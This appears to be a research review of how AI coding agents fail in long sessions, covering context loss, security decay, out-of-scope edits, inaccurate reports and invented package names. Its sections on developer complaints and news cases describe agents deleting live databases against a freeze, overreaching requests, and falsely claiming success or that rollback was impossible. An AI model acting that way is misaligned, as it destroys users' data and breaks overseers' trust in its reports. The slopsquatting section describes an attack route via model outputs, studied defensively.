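An outdated copy of a file does harm only if the agent relies on it. The edits that changed the file are also in the context window, so the model can often work out the current version. To test whether keeping the context up to date helps, Yu and colleagues built a tool, also called StateTape, that tracks each edit through the project. It removes or refreshes text that the edit has made outdated and fetches related code that the agent has not read. Across six models and three benchmarks, the tool produced the highest success rate in all 18 combinations. It raised the success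 rate over the unmodified agent by an average of 2.7 to 4.9 percentage points, depending on the benchmark.

Each gain was small. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, solved 30 of the 48 version-to-version tasks with the tool and 28 without it. The consistency of the gains is more persuasive than any single result. The tasks were also the same with and without the tool, so differences in difficulty cannot explain the gains. However, the tool both removes old copies and supplies missing code, so the results don't show how much harm the old copies did by themselves.

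Developers also edit files while an agent is working on them. Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code*, found that users changed code in 59% of SWE-chat sessions. They then built SWE-Touch, a test that simulates an especially awkward case, in which the user's edit is wrong.

The test uses 200 repair tasks from a standard benchmark. For each task, a separate agent prepares a plausible edit, seven lines long on average, that conflicts with the correct repair. When the agent under test opens the relevant code, the test software applies the edit and sends a message attributing it to the user, up to three times per task. Nine models attempted every task with and without these interruptions, three times each.

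| Model | Tasks solved without the edit | Tasks solved with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.5% | 79.2% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 76.5% | 62.7% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 75.7% | 66.2% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 75.2% | 70.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74.8% | 63.8% |
| GLM 5.1 | 72.7% | 68.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 70.3% | 64.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 57.2% | 40.7% |

The average loss was 7.7 percentage points. The two strongest models each lost less than two points, but on 25 longer tasks from another benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 56% to 46% and GPT-5.5 from 64% to 56%.

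Interruption alone does not explain these losses. When Tan and colleagues gave seven of the models a harmless edit instead, the average success rate changed by 0.1 points, whereas the conflicting edit lowered it by 7.2 points. They also tested the message and the edit separately on four of the models. The message alone had no consistent effect, while the edit alone lowered success rates by between 1.0 and 9.5 points.

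Tan and colleagues examined the failures on tasks that the same model had solved without the edit. In 63.3% of them, the user's conflicting code was still active at the end. The agent may not have detected the change in some of these cases, and in others it may have detected it but left the code alone because it appeared to be the user's choice, which is often sensible. Claude Opus 4.8 kept the conflicting code in only 17.2% of its failures and more often replaced it with an incorrect fix. The test therefore measures how well agents handle a changed file, and relying on outdated information about the file is only one reason they fail.

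### Early mistakes carry forward

If an agent guesses in the first few minutes that the sales dates are in local time, its later code and tests may all rely on that guess. If the developer then corrects it, the agent has to weigh the correction against everything it has already written.

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by giving models the same task in different ways. One version supplied the full instructions in a single message. Another split them into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. A third listed all the pieces in one message, to check that splitting the instructions had not lost information.

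Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was 39% lower on average when the instructions arrived in pieces. For writing Python functions, GPT-4.1 scored 96.6% with the full instructions, 88.7% with the instructions as a list, and 72.6% with them spread over several turns. OpenAI's o3 scored 86.4%, 87.2% and 53.0% respectively. These models are now old, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to current agents.

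The researchers found that the models tended to attempt a full solution too early, fill in missing details with assumptions, and then rely on that first attempt. A further experiment supports this explanation. The simulated user gave the requirements in pieces, then repeated them all in one final message. This raised GPT-4o's score on four of the task types from 59.1% to 76.6%, still below the 90.9% it scored when the same list was the only message. The model had all the requirements in both cases, so the earlier conversation itself was lowering its score.

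Errors can also build up in the files, even if the agent starts each task with an empty context. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested this in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*. They gave 19 models documents from 52 fields, together with pairs of edits that should cancel out. For example, a model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back in date order, which should reproduce the original ledger. Each edit took place in a fresh session that contained only the current documents, so any errors could not come from forgetting or compacting a long conversation.

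After 20 edits, or ten such pairs, the documents that Gemini 3.1 Pro edited matched the originals with a score of 80.9%, compared with 73.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 71.5% for GPT-5.4. Most of the damage came from a few large errors rather than many small ones. For GPT-5.4, about 81% of the loss came from pairs of edits that lowered the score by at least ten points, and 55% of its runs contained at least one such pair. An agent could therefore complete many edits perfectly and then make a serious error in the next one.

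The losses accumulated without speeding up. GPT-5.4 scored 94.3% after the first pair of edits. If each later pair had caused the same proportional loss, the score after ten pairs would have been about 56%, but it was 71.5%. In this experiment, errors add up because they stay in the documents, not because the model makes more of them with each edit.

The exception was Python code, on which 17 of the 19 models made all 20 edits with almost no loss, so the figures for other documents are a poor guide to code. But the Python result may not carry over to a growing application, because the documents were only a few thousand tokens long and the edits were designed to be reversible, unlike most changes to an application.

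### Security flaws over repeated revision

A date filter that starts out safe can become unsafe in a later revision. If the developer asks the agent to simplify the code, the agent might replace the parameterised query with one built by joining text, and the tests would still pass. The agent then starts the next round from the unsafe version. If the developer now asks for a faster chart, the agent has no reason to look at the query again.

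Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, found that code can become less secure as a model repeatedly revises it. They started with ten pieces of C and Java code that several analysis tools and expert reviewers had found free of vulnerabilities, and asked GPT-4o to revise each piece ten times in a row. They used four styles of request, and no human corrected the code between rounds. In one case, they gave the model only vague requests to improve a safe database function. By the second round it had removed the parameterised query, and by the fourth it was building queries by joining text.

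Pieces of code averaged 2.1 vulnerabilities in the first rounds, 4.7 in the middle ones and 6.2 in the last three. Shukla and colleagues report that critical vulnerabilities rose by 37.6% after five rounds. The original code had none, so the increase must be between two of the later versions.

Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with GPT-4o in *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, which mainly proposes a safeguard against such losses. They put 24 Python and Java programs through ten rounds of revision for each of four styles of request, and counted security findings with Semgrep. In 43.7% of the 96 chains of revisions, the final program had more findings than the original.

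| Request in each round | Vulnerabilities found (Shukla and colleagues) | Chains that ended with more findings (Chen and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Add features | 158 | 52.8% |
| Improve performance | 124 | 38.2% |
| Improve the code, with no stated aim | 67 | 44.5% |
| Improve security | 38 | 28.6% |

Requests for better security led to the fewest new flaws in both studies, but some still appeared. When Shukla and colleagues asked for better security, the model sometimes replaced standard cryptographic tools with its own versions or added layers of protection that did not work well together. The percentages from Chen and colleagues are best read as approximate, because none of the four corresponds to a whole number of the 24 chains for each style of request, and their average is 41% rather than 43.7%.

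This pattern could arise even if the model performs equally well in every round. If each revision had a 5.6% chance of adding a flaw that later rounds did not fix, about 44% of the chains would be worse after ten rounds. Some of the rise may also occur because the programs grow, since a scanner has more to find in a longer program. Shukla and colleagues found that vulnerabilities increased with code complexity, and requests for new features, which add the most code, produced the most flaws in both studies.

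GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these results are dated. Chen and colleagues also tested three other models but counted only critical and high-severity findings, so the rates cannot be compared directly with GPT-4o's 43.7%, which included minor findings. By this narrower measure, 10.5% of chains ended worse with GPT-5-Nano, 6.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2% with DeepSeek-V3. Revision made some programs less safe, but the average number of serious findings per program hardly changed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and fell slightly with DeepSeek-V3.

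Chen and colleagues also describe cases where code lost a protection and static analysis missed it. In one case, a model asked to simplify the code deleted a function that checked users' input. The queries were still parameterised, and Semgrep reported nothing new.

### Length, turns and difficulty

Yu and colleagues point to several benchmarks on which agents solve fewer tasks as the tasks get longer, even when each step is within the model's ability. A constant risk of error at each step would produce the same result, so these benchmarks can't show that length makes an agent less reliable at each step. Three of the experiments test this more directly because they repeat the same material at different lengths.

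Wang and colleagues varied the amount of text around a rule before the harness compacted it all into a summary. With 10,000 tokens of text from agent sessions, the share of rules that survived reached about 90%. That share fell as the text grew, and at 100,000 tokens gpt-oss-120b kept 36% with the better of two summary instructions. The summaries stayed roughly the same length, so ten times as much text had to fit into about the same space. The effect depends on how the harness summarises and might be smaller if summaries grew with the session.

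The number of compactions had much less effect on whether agents completed their tasks. Salle and colleagues ran the same tasks with compaction at different points, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. The two GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run on average at the lowest setting, and no more than about twice at the highest. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same at every setting. With frequent compaction, GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 when it had to reproduce machine learning papers, but it did no worse when it rebuilt command-line programs.

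These results come from a handful of tasks with two runs each, and they don't rule out that agents lose rules. The goal stayed the same throughout each run and the agent's work was in files, so it could recover most of what it needed by rereading them. An agent that has lost the rule against changing invoices can still build an excellent chart, and the chart's score would not reveal the problem.

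In the multi-turn experiments, the number of turns mattered less than whether the first message was complete. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues took 31 of their instructions and split each into two to eight pieces. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were much less reliable when an instruction was split across two messages than when they received it all at once, and splitting it further made little difference. A long session that begins with complete instructions may therefore avoid this problem.

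## Edits nobody asked for, and what the agent reports

In the compaction experiments, researchers set a rule and then checked whether the agent broke it. Ordinary sessions have no such check, so Tang and colleagues looked for complaints from developers, and Goel and colleagues looked for code in finished patches that the task's tests did not need. Neither approach can measure how often an agent makes an out-of-scope edit without reporting it.

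### What developers objected to

Tang and colleagues combined two collections of session logs. Developers had exported 14,789 sessions with a tool called SpecStory and published them alongside their code. The other 5,785 came from SWE-chat. About 12,200 sessions took place in a code editor and about 8,300 on the command line, where developers tend to give the agent larger tasks.

The researchers looked for episodes in which an agent departed from what the developer had said or meant, and the developer then corrected it or pushed back. GPT-5.4 did the reading, in three passes:

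1. It read each session as a whole, because a complaint in the eighth message may refer to an instruction in the third. It wrote a record of each apparent episode, with quotations, and produced 29,896 records.
2. It checked whether the quotations in each record supported the description. This left 16,118 episodes, or 54% of the records.
3. It labelled each remaining episode by form, cause, damage and resolution.

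Two human reviewers then checked 200 of the surviving records and accepted 93% as genuine. They also read 30 full sessions and rated the extraction's completeness at 1.77 out of 2 on average. The labels are less certain than the episodes. GPT-5.4 matched the reviewers' agreed answer 84% of the time on the form of the problem, 72% on its cause and 64% on the severity of the damage.

| What the agent did | All episodes | In code editors | On the command line |
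|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38.33% | 32.26% | 49.49% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 26.95% | 28.39% | 24.31% |
| Reported its own work inaccurately | 22.58% | 20.36% | 26.66% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% | 22.89% | 8.49% |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.56% | 12.78% | 9.30% |
| Went beyond the request | 10.20% | 11.50% | 7.80% |
| Ran a command wrongly | 2.87% | 2.09% | 4.32% |

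The columns add up to more than 100% because about 30% of episodes have more than one label. The percentages are shares of complaints, not of sessions. Tang and colleagues use "overreach" for going beyond the request. Its 10.20% share comes to about 1,640 episodes, or one for every 12 or 13 sessions. For broken instructions, there is about one episode for every three sessions.

In one case of overreach, a developer asked why the second slide of a presentation was showing in landscape. The agent took the question as a complaint and changed the shape of the slides. The developer had wanted an explanation, and replied that the whole presentation should be in widescreen landscape.

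Out-of-scope edits are spread over at least three rows of the table, so neither the overreach figure nor the other published shares show what proportion of complaints concern them. If a developer bans changes to the invoice page and the agent changes it anyway, the episode probably counts as a broken instruction. An out-of-scope edit made after a vague request may count as a misreading, a label that 39% of the overreach episodes also carry. Broken instructions also include behaviour unrelated to edits, such as an agent that keeps asking for confirmation after the developer has told it to stop.

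Episodes also tended to recur within a project. A session contained an episode 52% of the time when the previous session had one, and 34% of the time when the previous session had none. These rates imply that roughly four in ten sessions contained at least one episode. The recurrence may reflect a persistent fault in the agent or the project, or it could reflect the developer, since some people complain more readily than others.

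### Why the causes remain unclear

Tang and colleagues attributed only 4.30% of the episodes to lost context, a failure to carry forward something established earlier in the session. This seems hard to reconcile with the experiments in which agents lost rules during compaction.

That kind of loss is hard to detect in the logs, however. When compaction removes a rule from the model's context, the developer's original message stays in the log, so the episode looks like a failure to follow a clear instruction. The researchers used that label, the most common at 36.49% of episodes, where they could find no more specific cause. They could not determine any cause for another 26.85%. Nearly two-thirds of the episodes therefore have no identified mechanism, and lost context could account for some of them.

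Most sessions were also short, with a median of three developer messages in code editors and five on the command line, so many probably ended before compaction. The 4.30% is best read as the share of complaints with visible signs of forgetting. It is weak evidence of how much forgetting contributes to failures in sessions that last several hours.

Of the remaining labels, unclear instructions accounted for 15.36% of episodes, and the agent acting before it had looked closely enough at the project accounted for 11.11%. In 2.44%, the agent followed its usual practice instead of the developer's stated preference, for example by adding checks to a script the developer had asked to keep minimal.

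### Reports of work that was not finished

In most inaccurate reports, the agent claimed success prematurely. One developer asked an agent to go through a task item by item and confirm that the feature worked. The agent replied that all ten items were in place and the feature was complete. The developer then tried to add an entry and got an error, because the database lacked a column the feature needed.

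In 27.56% of these episodes the agent had also broken an instruction, typically by reporting that it had met a condition when it had not. The researchers could not determine the cause of almost half of the inaccurate reports. An agent can write the same report whether it never ran a check or ran the wrong one, so a developer who sees only the report cannot tell which happened.

This category covers false claims but not omissions, so it does not measure edits the agent doesn't report. For example, the message "filter added, all tests pass" can be true even if the agent also changed how invoices are rounded.

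The study probably also missed some cases in which an agent reported a change it never made. Many coding tools show file edits and commands outside the chat, so a log may contain the agent's promise to make a change but no record of whether it did. Tang and colleagues discarded about 4,900 such records as unprovable, more than the roughly 3,640 inaccurate reports they kept. The agent may have made the promised change in some of the discarded cases and not in others.

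### How much damage the episodes caused

In 90.50% of episodes, the only harm was extra effort for the developer or lost trust. Another 8.44% caused easily reversible damage, usually to the code the developer was working on. Eleven episodes (0.07%) caused damage that was hard to reverse.

Five of those 11 affected systems outside the project. In one, a developer wanted help with passwordless login, and the agent repeatedly changed the settings of a cloud service that held the users' accounts. The developer said this destroyed existing user data and that a later change would have deleted the accounts again. In other serious episodes, an agent finalised a release without confirmation, or rewrote a project's history and deleted work the developer had not yet saved to it.

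The exact figure of 0.07% is somewhat uncertain because GPT-5.4 agreed with the human reviewers less on severity than on any other label. When the researchers repeated the whole analysis on 500 sessions with Claude Opus 4.8, episodes with hard-to-reverse damage again made up less than 2% of the total. Such damage was evidently rare among the complaints, but 500 sessions are too few to confirm a rate below one in a thousand.

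Tang and colleagues warn that low damage does not show that the agents are safe by themselves, because developers may have caught problems before they spread. Of the 1,504 episodes with a visible resolution, 91.49% ended when the agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back, and only 2.99% ended when the agent corrected itself without prompting. The warning is reasonable, but these percentages exaggerate the contrast because the study included an episode only if the developer objected. It would usually have missed mistakes that an agent noticed and fixed first.

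Damaging episodes affected outside systems more often on the command line (7.82%) than in code editors (1.60%). Command-line agents more often deploy software and call online services, so their mistakes can reach more systems. The two groups of users also used different agents for different work, so the interface alone may not explain the gap.

Complaints became less frequent between February 2025 and April 2026, with a fitted decline of about 0.008 episodes per developer message each month. As a share of the total, broken instructions and inaccurate reports grew, while overreach, faulty code and wrong diagnoses shrank.

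A problem's share can grow even as the problem becomes less common. If the total falls from 100 episodes to 60 while inaccurate reports rise from 20% to 25%, their number drops from 20 to 15. The share of broken instructions rose in both code editors and the command line when the researchers analysed them separately. The rise in inaccurate reports was not statistically significant in either group alone, so it may partly reflect the growing number of command-line sessions, where such reports are more common. Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards correct code and completed tasks more than obedience to restrictions or honest reporting. That would fit the changing mix of problems, but they did not test it.

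### Edits that nobody noticed

The study counts an episode only when a developer objects, so it can't measure how often agents make edits without reporting them. It probably misses these edits more often than other failures, because developers are less likely to object to a change the agent hasn't mentioned. It also misses changes that developers notice and undo without comment.

The discarded records give some idea of how much may be missing. In about 2,060 of them, GPT-5.4 criticised the agent for doing something unrequested, but there was no sign that the developer minded. That is more than the roughly 1,640 overreach episodes the researchers kept. The agent may have announced many of these actions, and the developer may have welcomed them, so the figure is not a count of silent edits. It is also incomplete, because GPT-5.4 was instructed to leave out actions that drew no objection and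 recorded these only because it failed to follow that instruction.

This limit also affects the trend over time. Complaints per message would fall if agents improved, but also if developers handed over more work and read less of the result. You can't tell from session logs alone which of these caused a drop.

To count silent edits, researchers would need the request, the patch and the agent's final message from the same session. They could mark every change outside the request and check whether the message mentioned it. Deciding what the request covered would be the difficult step, since developers leave much of what they want unsaid.

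### Counting the code that tests do not need

Goel and colleagues at Microsoft examined the patches directly, so they did not need to rely on complaints. They ran 18 models in the command-line version of GitHub Copilot on two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 Python tasks from real projects and yielded 6,728 successful patches. DeepSWE has 113 longer tasks in five programming languages and yielded 932.

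As described earlier, a block of changed lines counts as needed if undoing it makes the task's tests fail. The patch's score, which the researchers call necessity precision, is:

`necessity precision = needed blocks / all blocks`

Suppose a patch for the date filter contains eight blocks of code. Undoing any one of seven blocks, such as the one that adds the start-date box or the one that adds the condition in the database query, makes a test fail. The eighth block makes the filter treat an empty end date as today. No test leaves the end date empty, so the tests still pass without this block. Seven of the eight blocks are needed to pass the tests, so the patch scores 7/8, or 0.875.

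The main comparisons use only blocks of code and leave out tests, documentation, configuration files and comments. This is because the benchmark replaces the agent's test files with its own before grading, so its results can't show whether the agent's tests were needed.

Undoing blocks one at a time can overcount or undercount unneeded edits. If two blocks each prevent the same error, undoing either one alone breaks no test, so both count as unneeded even though the program needs one of them. But a block that mixes an essential line with a pointless renaming counts as needed.

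The average agent patch on SWE-bench Verified scored 0.887, so about 11% of its code blocks were unneeded. This average understates the share of unneeded code blocks for both agents and developers, because a patch with a single code block always scores 1. Undoing that block restores the original code, which fails the tests. Half of the developers' patches had only one block. Across all the agents' patches combined, about 26% of the code blocks were unneeded, compared with the 33% mentioned earlier for developers.

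To test whether unneeded blocks affect the program, the researchers had GPT-6.1 Sol write short scripts that call the changed code. They ran the scripts with and without each block. Of the 3,559 unneeded blocks they could test this way, 89% changed the program's behaviour. Some made it raise an error on inputs close to those in the tests, and others suppressed one. A reviewer who skips these blocks as harmless could therefore miss a change in behaviour.

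Before their main experiments, Goel and colleagues registered a prediction that much of the excess would be left over from debugging. For code, the results contradicted this. Of the 3,987 unneeded blocks, 83% came from steps where the agent was writing its solution, and only 154 came from steps where it was exploring the project or testing an idea.

Models with similar success rates left very different amounts of unneeded code. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 80.6% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks and left 0.34 unneeded blocks per successful task, while Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 81.4% and left 1.23. On DeepSWE, models that solved more tasks tended to leave a larger share of unneeded code. The harness seemed to matter much less, since scores hardly changed when the researchers ran some of the same models in Claude Code and other agents.

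### Whether agents over-edit more than developers

On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer who originally did the task, but much of the difference came from tests. When Goel and colleagues counted only code, the median model changed fewer lines than the developer (0.86 times as many).

The added tests are often useful. The researchers planted 1,962 small bugs in patched code, and the agents' tests caught 68.1% of them. The existing tests in the same files caught 45.6%, and the benchmark's own tests caught 77.1%.

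On SWE-bench Verified, agents scored slightly higher than developers for necessity, at 0.887 to 0.864. Eleven of the 18 models left significantly less unneeded code than developers, and three left significantly more, all of them versions of Gemini Flash. On DeepSWE, agents averaged 0.797 and developers 0.785. That lead disappears when each model is compared with developers on the same tasks, and no model was significantly better than developers in that comparison.

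The lead on SWE-bench Verified depends on the tests, which don't cover everything a good patch should do. Goel and colleagues therefore applied a stricter check to the blocks the tests had marked as unneeded. They ran the same short scripts on the developer's version of the program. If the developer's version behaved like the agent's patch with the block in place, they reclassified the block as needed.

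In the date filter, the eighth block counts as needed if the developer's filter also treats an empty end date as today, and the patch then scores 8/8. If the developer's filter rejects an empty date, the block stays unneeded and the score remains 0.875.

| A code block counts as needed if | Agents | Developers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task's tests fail without it | 0.887 | 0.864 | +0.023 |
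| The tests fail, or it changes behaviour as the developer's patch does | 0.925 | 0.970 | −0.045 |
| The tests fail, or it changes behaviour in any way | 0.978 | 0.970 | +0.008 |

Under the stricter check, the agents go from 2.3 percentage points ahead to 4.5 behind. It reclassified 35% of the agents' unneeded blocks but 84% of the developers'. The method itself produces a large gap of this kind because the developer's patch is the standard. Any developer block that changes behaviour matches it automatically, while an agent's block has to match the developer's choices. The last row removes this advantage by accepting any change in behaviour, including changes nobody wanted, and the agents move slightly ahead again.

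None of the three rules settles whether agents over-edit more than people. The first penalises sensible code that the tests miss, and the second treats one developer's solution as the only correct one. The results do count against the common inference that agents over-edit because their patches are larger, since much of the extra code is tests rather than unneeded code.

### Unneeded is not the same as out of scope

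The necessity score is only a loose guide to scope, as the rewritten date function showed. The stricter check comes somewhat closer to measuring unrequested changes. It found 1,586 agent blocks, about one in ten, that changed the program's behaviour where the developer's version kept the behaviour it would have had without them. Goel and colleagues call these changes unrequested, but they based the label on what the developer did, not on what the request said. Some of the changes could be improvements that the developer would have accepted.

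The researchers prepared 80 blocks for people to label as required or over-editing, which could help separate welcome additions from excess, but they have not yet collected the labels. The benchmark tasks also lack the most damaging kind of out-of-scope edit, a change to something the developer has put off limits, like the invoice page, because no developer is present to set such limits. The study graded only the patches, so it doesn't show whether the agents mentioned their extra changes.

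### Agents that deleted live data

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, which sells an online coding platform. He had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025). By the eighth day, he was complaining of "rogue changes, lies, code overwrites, and making up fake data", Tom's Hardware reported.

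On the ninth day, Lemkin discovered that the agent had deleted a live database of records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, despite a project freeze that should have prevented any changes. According to Fortune (2025), the agent reported, when questioned, that it had run commands without authorisation. It also reported that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, would not work, but Lemkin recovered the data manually.

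The agent broke an instruction and also gave a false report, which could have done more harm because the data might have stayed lost if Lemkin had believed it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. Lemkin later told Fortune that, knowing more about how such tools behave, he would have challenged the agent's account instead of relying on it.

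A similar deletion occurred on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. Its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was trying to fix a mismatch in login credentials. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane said the agent deleted the live database and its backups in nine seconds, with a single request to the hosting company, Railway. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reproduces text in which the agent acknowledged that Crane "never asked me to delete anything".

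This case is better documented than most because the hosting company published its own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. It is less clear that the agent broke a specific rule. The agent cited a standing instruction that, as quoted by ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, banned destructive commands in Git, the program that records a project's history. That wording does not cover deleting storage at a hosting company, as the agent did, but the deletion was still plainly out of scope.

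The agent's confession is weak evidence of why it deleted the database. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* notes that coding agents run on the same obsequious models as consumer chatbots. Such a model is likely to apologize abjectly when an upset user demands an explanation, whatever caused the deletion. The Replit agent's statement that it had panicked is weak evidence for the same reason.

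A single case can show that a failure is possible with a commercial product in ordinary use, and which protections were missing. At PocketOS, the agent had credentials with broad permissions, and the backups were on the same storage volume as the live data, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*. Crane blamed Railway more than Cursor. PocketOS eventually got its data back, and Tom's Hardware reports that Railway now holds all deletions for 48 hours so that customers can undo them. If that delay had already been in place, PocketOS could have quickly undone the same deletion, so the size of the loss is a poor measure of how badly the model behaved.

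A case like this also can't show how often agents delete live data, because nobody reports on the sessions in which an agent had the same access and did nothing wrong, and a nine-second deletion is more newsworthy than a changed invoice total. Tang and colleagues found only 11 episodes of hard-to-reverse damage among more than 16,000 complaints, so the cases in the news are far from typical.

They also vary in how the agent reports what it did. In September 2026, a developer said that Claude Code had deleted about 48,000 of his working files in just over 100 seconds (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'I broke something'*). According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer had told the agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone, and ten earlier repair tasks had gone well. But the test copy contained 614 folders that were pointers to the originals. When the agent cleaned up the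 copy, it followed the pointers and deleted the real files.

This time the agent itself told the developer to stop and read its message because it had broken something. The account comes from a Reddit post that has since disappeared, so it is less well supported than the PocketOS case. If the account is accurate, the deletion was far outside the request, but the developer learned of it from the agent.

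## Invented packages and scam addresses in generated code

An AI assistant can write code that leads the developer to somebody else's malware, even when the request is harmless and the assistant does only what was asked. The model may invent a package name, and an attacker may have registered that name. It may also repeat a scam website's address that it learned from the web. Researchers have counted how often models produce such names and addresses, but they have far less evidence about how often they harm anyone.

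### Package names that models make up

Suppose the agent building the date filter is adding a ready-made pop-up calendar. It writes a command to install a calendar package and a line of code that imports it. Unless the agent looks the package up, the model generates the name like any other text, by predicting what is likely to come next. Usually this produces a real name that appears often in the training data, but sometimes it produces a plausible name for a package that doesn't exist.

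Some invented package names blend two real ones. Aikido, a security company, describes one that its researcher Charlie Eriksen found in January 2026. Real agents were trying to run it, although no package had ever existed under that name and nobody had planted the name. Eriksen registered it himself.

An invented package name usually causes only an installation error, because the registry has no such package. But anyone can register the name. An attacker can look for names that models keep inventing, publish malware under one of them, and wait for an assistant to suggest it to a developer who trusts the suggestion. This is called slopsquatting, a term that *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation. Slopsquatting resembles typosquatting, an older trick in which attackers register misspellings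 of popular package names.

An attacker can exploit an invented name only if a model invents it again. In *Package Hallucinations*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) found that when they repeated the same request ten times, about 45% of invented names came back every time and about 60% came back at least once. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026), a research demonstration of what became known in July 2026 as HalluSquatting, showed that coding assistants can also get the addresses of code repositories wrong in ways that an outsider could exploit.

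### How often models invent names

In 2024, Spracklen and colleagues tested 16 models, which invented 205,474 different package names. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models, which anyone can download and run. The tested models are now long out of date.

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) repeated the test on five newer models in April 2026. Each model received the same set of nearly 40,000 requests from the 2024 study, half for Python and half for JavaScript. About half the requests were questions from Stack Overflow, a programming help site, and a language model wrote the rest. The five models produced 199,840 answers.

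Churilov extracted the package names from the install commands and import statements in each answer. In November 2026, he checked the possibly invented names against the two main registries, PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. He used two independent methods for each registry and repeated the checks at least 12 hours later. He counted a name as invented if no package had it when the model wrote the answer, even if somebody registered it afterwards.

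These checks corrected a substantial error in earlier versions of Churilov's study, which had counted some correct import statements as inventions. Python code often imports a package under a different name from the one used to install it. For example, developers install the image library Pillow but import it as PIL. The earlier versions also relied on old lists of package names. Fixing these and some smaller problems lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

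| Model | Share of package mentions that were invented | Share of generations with an invented name | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the worst rate in the first column, with about 5% of its package mentions invented, but the best in the second, with about 2% of all its generations, including refusals, containing an invented name. The main reason is that it refused about 315 of every 1,000 requests, counting answers with no usable code as refusals. A refusal names no packages, so it lowers the second rate without changing the first. The other 685 answers named about 490 packages, of which about 25 were invented, and those 25 appeared in 21 or 22 answers.

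Excluding refusals, about 3.1% of GPT-5.4-mini's answers contained an invented package name. That would put it in the middle of the five models, below Gemini 2.5 Pro (3.7%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (3.4%). Its answers also named fewer packages than theirs, so it had fewer chances to invent one.

The rate per mention better shows whether a developer can trust a package name that a model suggests. The rate per generation is closer to how often a developer would see an invented name, but it makes a model look safer when it refuses to help. Churilov ran GPT-5.4-mini at its lowest reasoning setting to save money, so that model's refusal rate may not be typical.

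All five models invented package names more often in Python (4.4% to 6.0% of mentions) than in JavaScript (1.7% to 2.9%), the reverse of the 2024 result. They also invented names more often for requests written by a language model than for questions from Stack Overflow, so an overall rate depends partly on the mix of requests.

### Comparing the rates with 2024 and with agents

The new rates are close to the 2024 average for commercial models, but the two studies collected package names somewhat differently. Spracklen and colleagues searched the answers for install commands, and also asked the models which packages their code needed and which they would recommend. Churilov counted only install commands and import statements. A small difference, such as 5.2% versus 5.0%, therefore means little.

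The drop for open models is much larger, from an average of 21.7% to 4.8% for DeepSeek V3.2. But the lower figure comes from a single large model, and Churilov warns that smaller open models may still have rates like those of 2024.

Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, tested one of these smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B, on 300 requests for Python code. If their detector flagged a package name, the model got a second attempt. Both attempts failed for 0% to 10% of routine requests, but for 40% to 73% of requests worded to elicit an invented package. The wording of a request can evidently matter far more than the differences between the five models in Churilov's table.

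Raj and Sahu also report that half of their detector's 179 flags, many of them for the same few names, were for packages already on PyPI, which they describe as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. These would be alarming if attackers had registered them, but a lookalike is not necessarily malware. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, looked up four of the names and found packages that had been dormant for years. One of them, last released in 2012, formats text tables, while the developer would have wanted a tool that extracts tables from PDF files, so installing it would still be a mistake.

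The figure of one half is also probably too high. Of the 90 flags for names already on PyPI, 54 were for names such as PIL, which are correct in an import statement. The detector read import statements as well as install commands, so many of these flags may have been on correct code.

These tests don't measure how often a current coding agent would install an invented package. The models Churilov tested are not today's strongest, and they answered in a single message without tools. An agent can search the registry and gets an error message when an installation fails, so it can often correct the name. But if an attacker has already registered the name, the package can install without an error.

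Schipper collected the install commands that his agents proposed in August 2026. The commands named 34 different packages, and the only one missing from the registries was a package he had written himself and never published. The result is encouraging, but the sample is far too small to show that agents are better. Even if 4% of names were invented, a sample of 34 would include none of them about 25% of the time.

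### From an invented name to malware

An invented package name can do harm only if somebody registers it. The five models had invented 2,282 different names, and Churilov found that about six months later, 25 of them (1.1%) belonged to a registered package.

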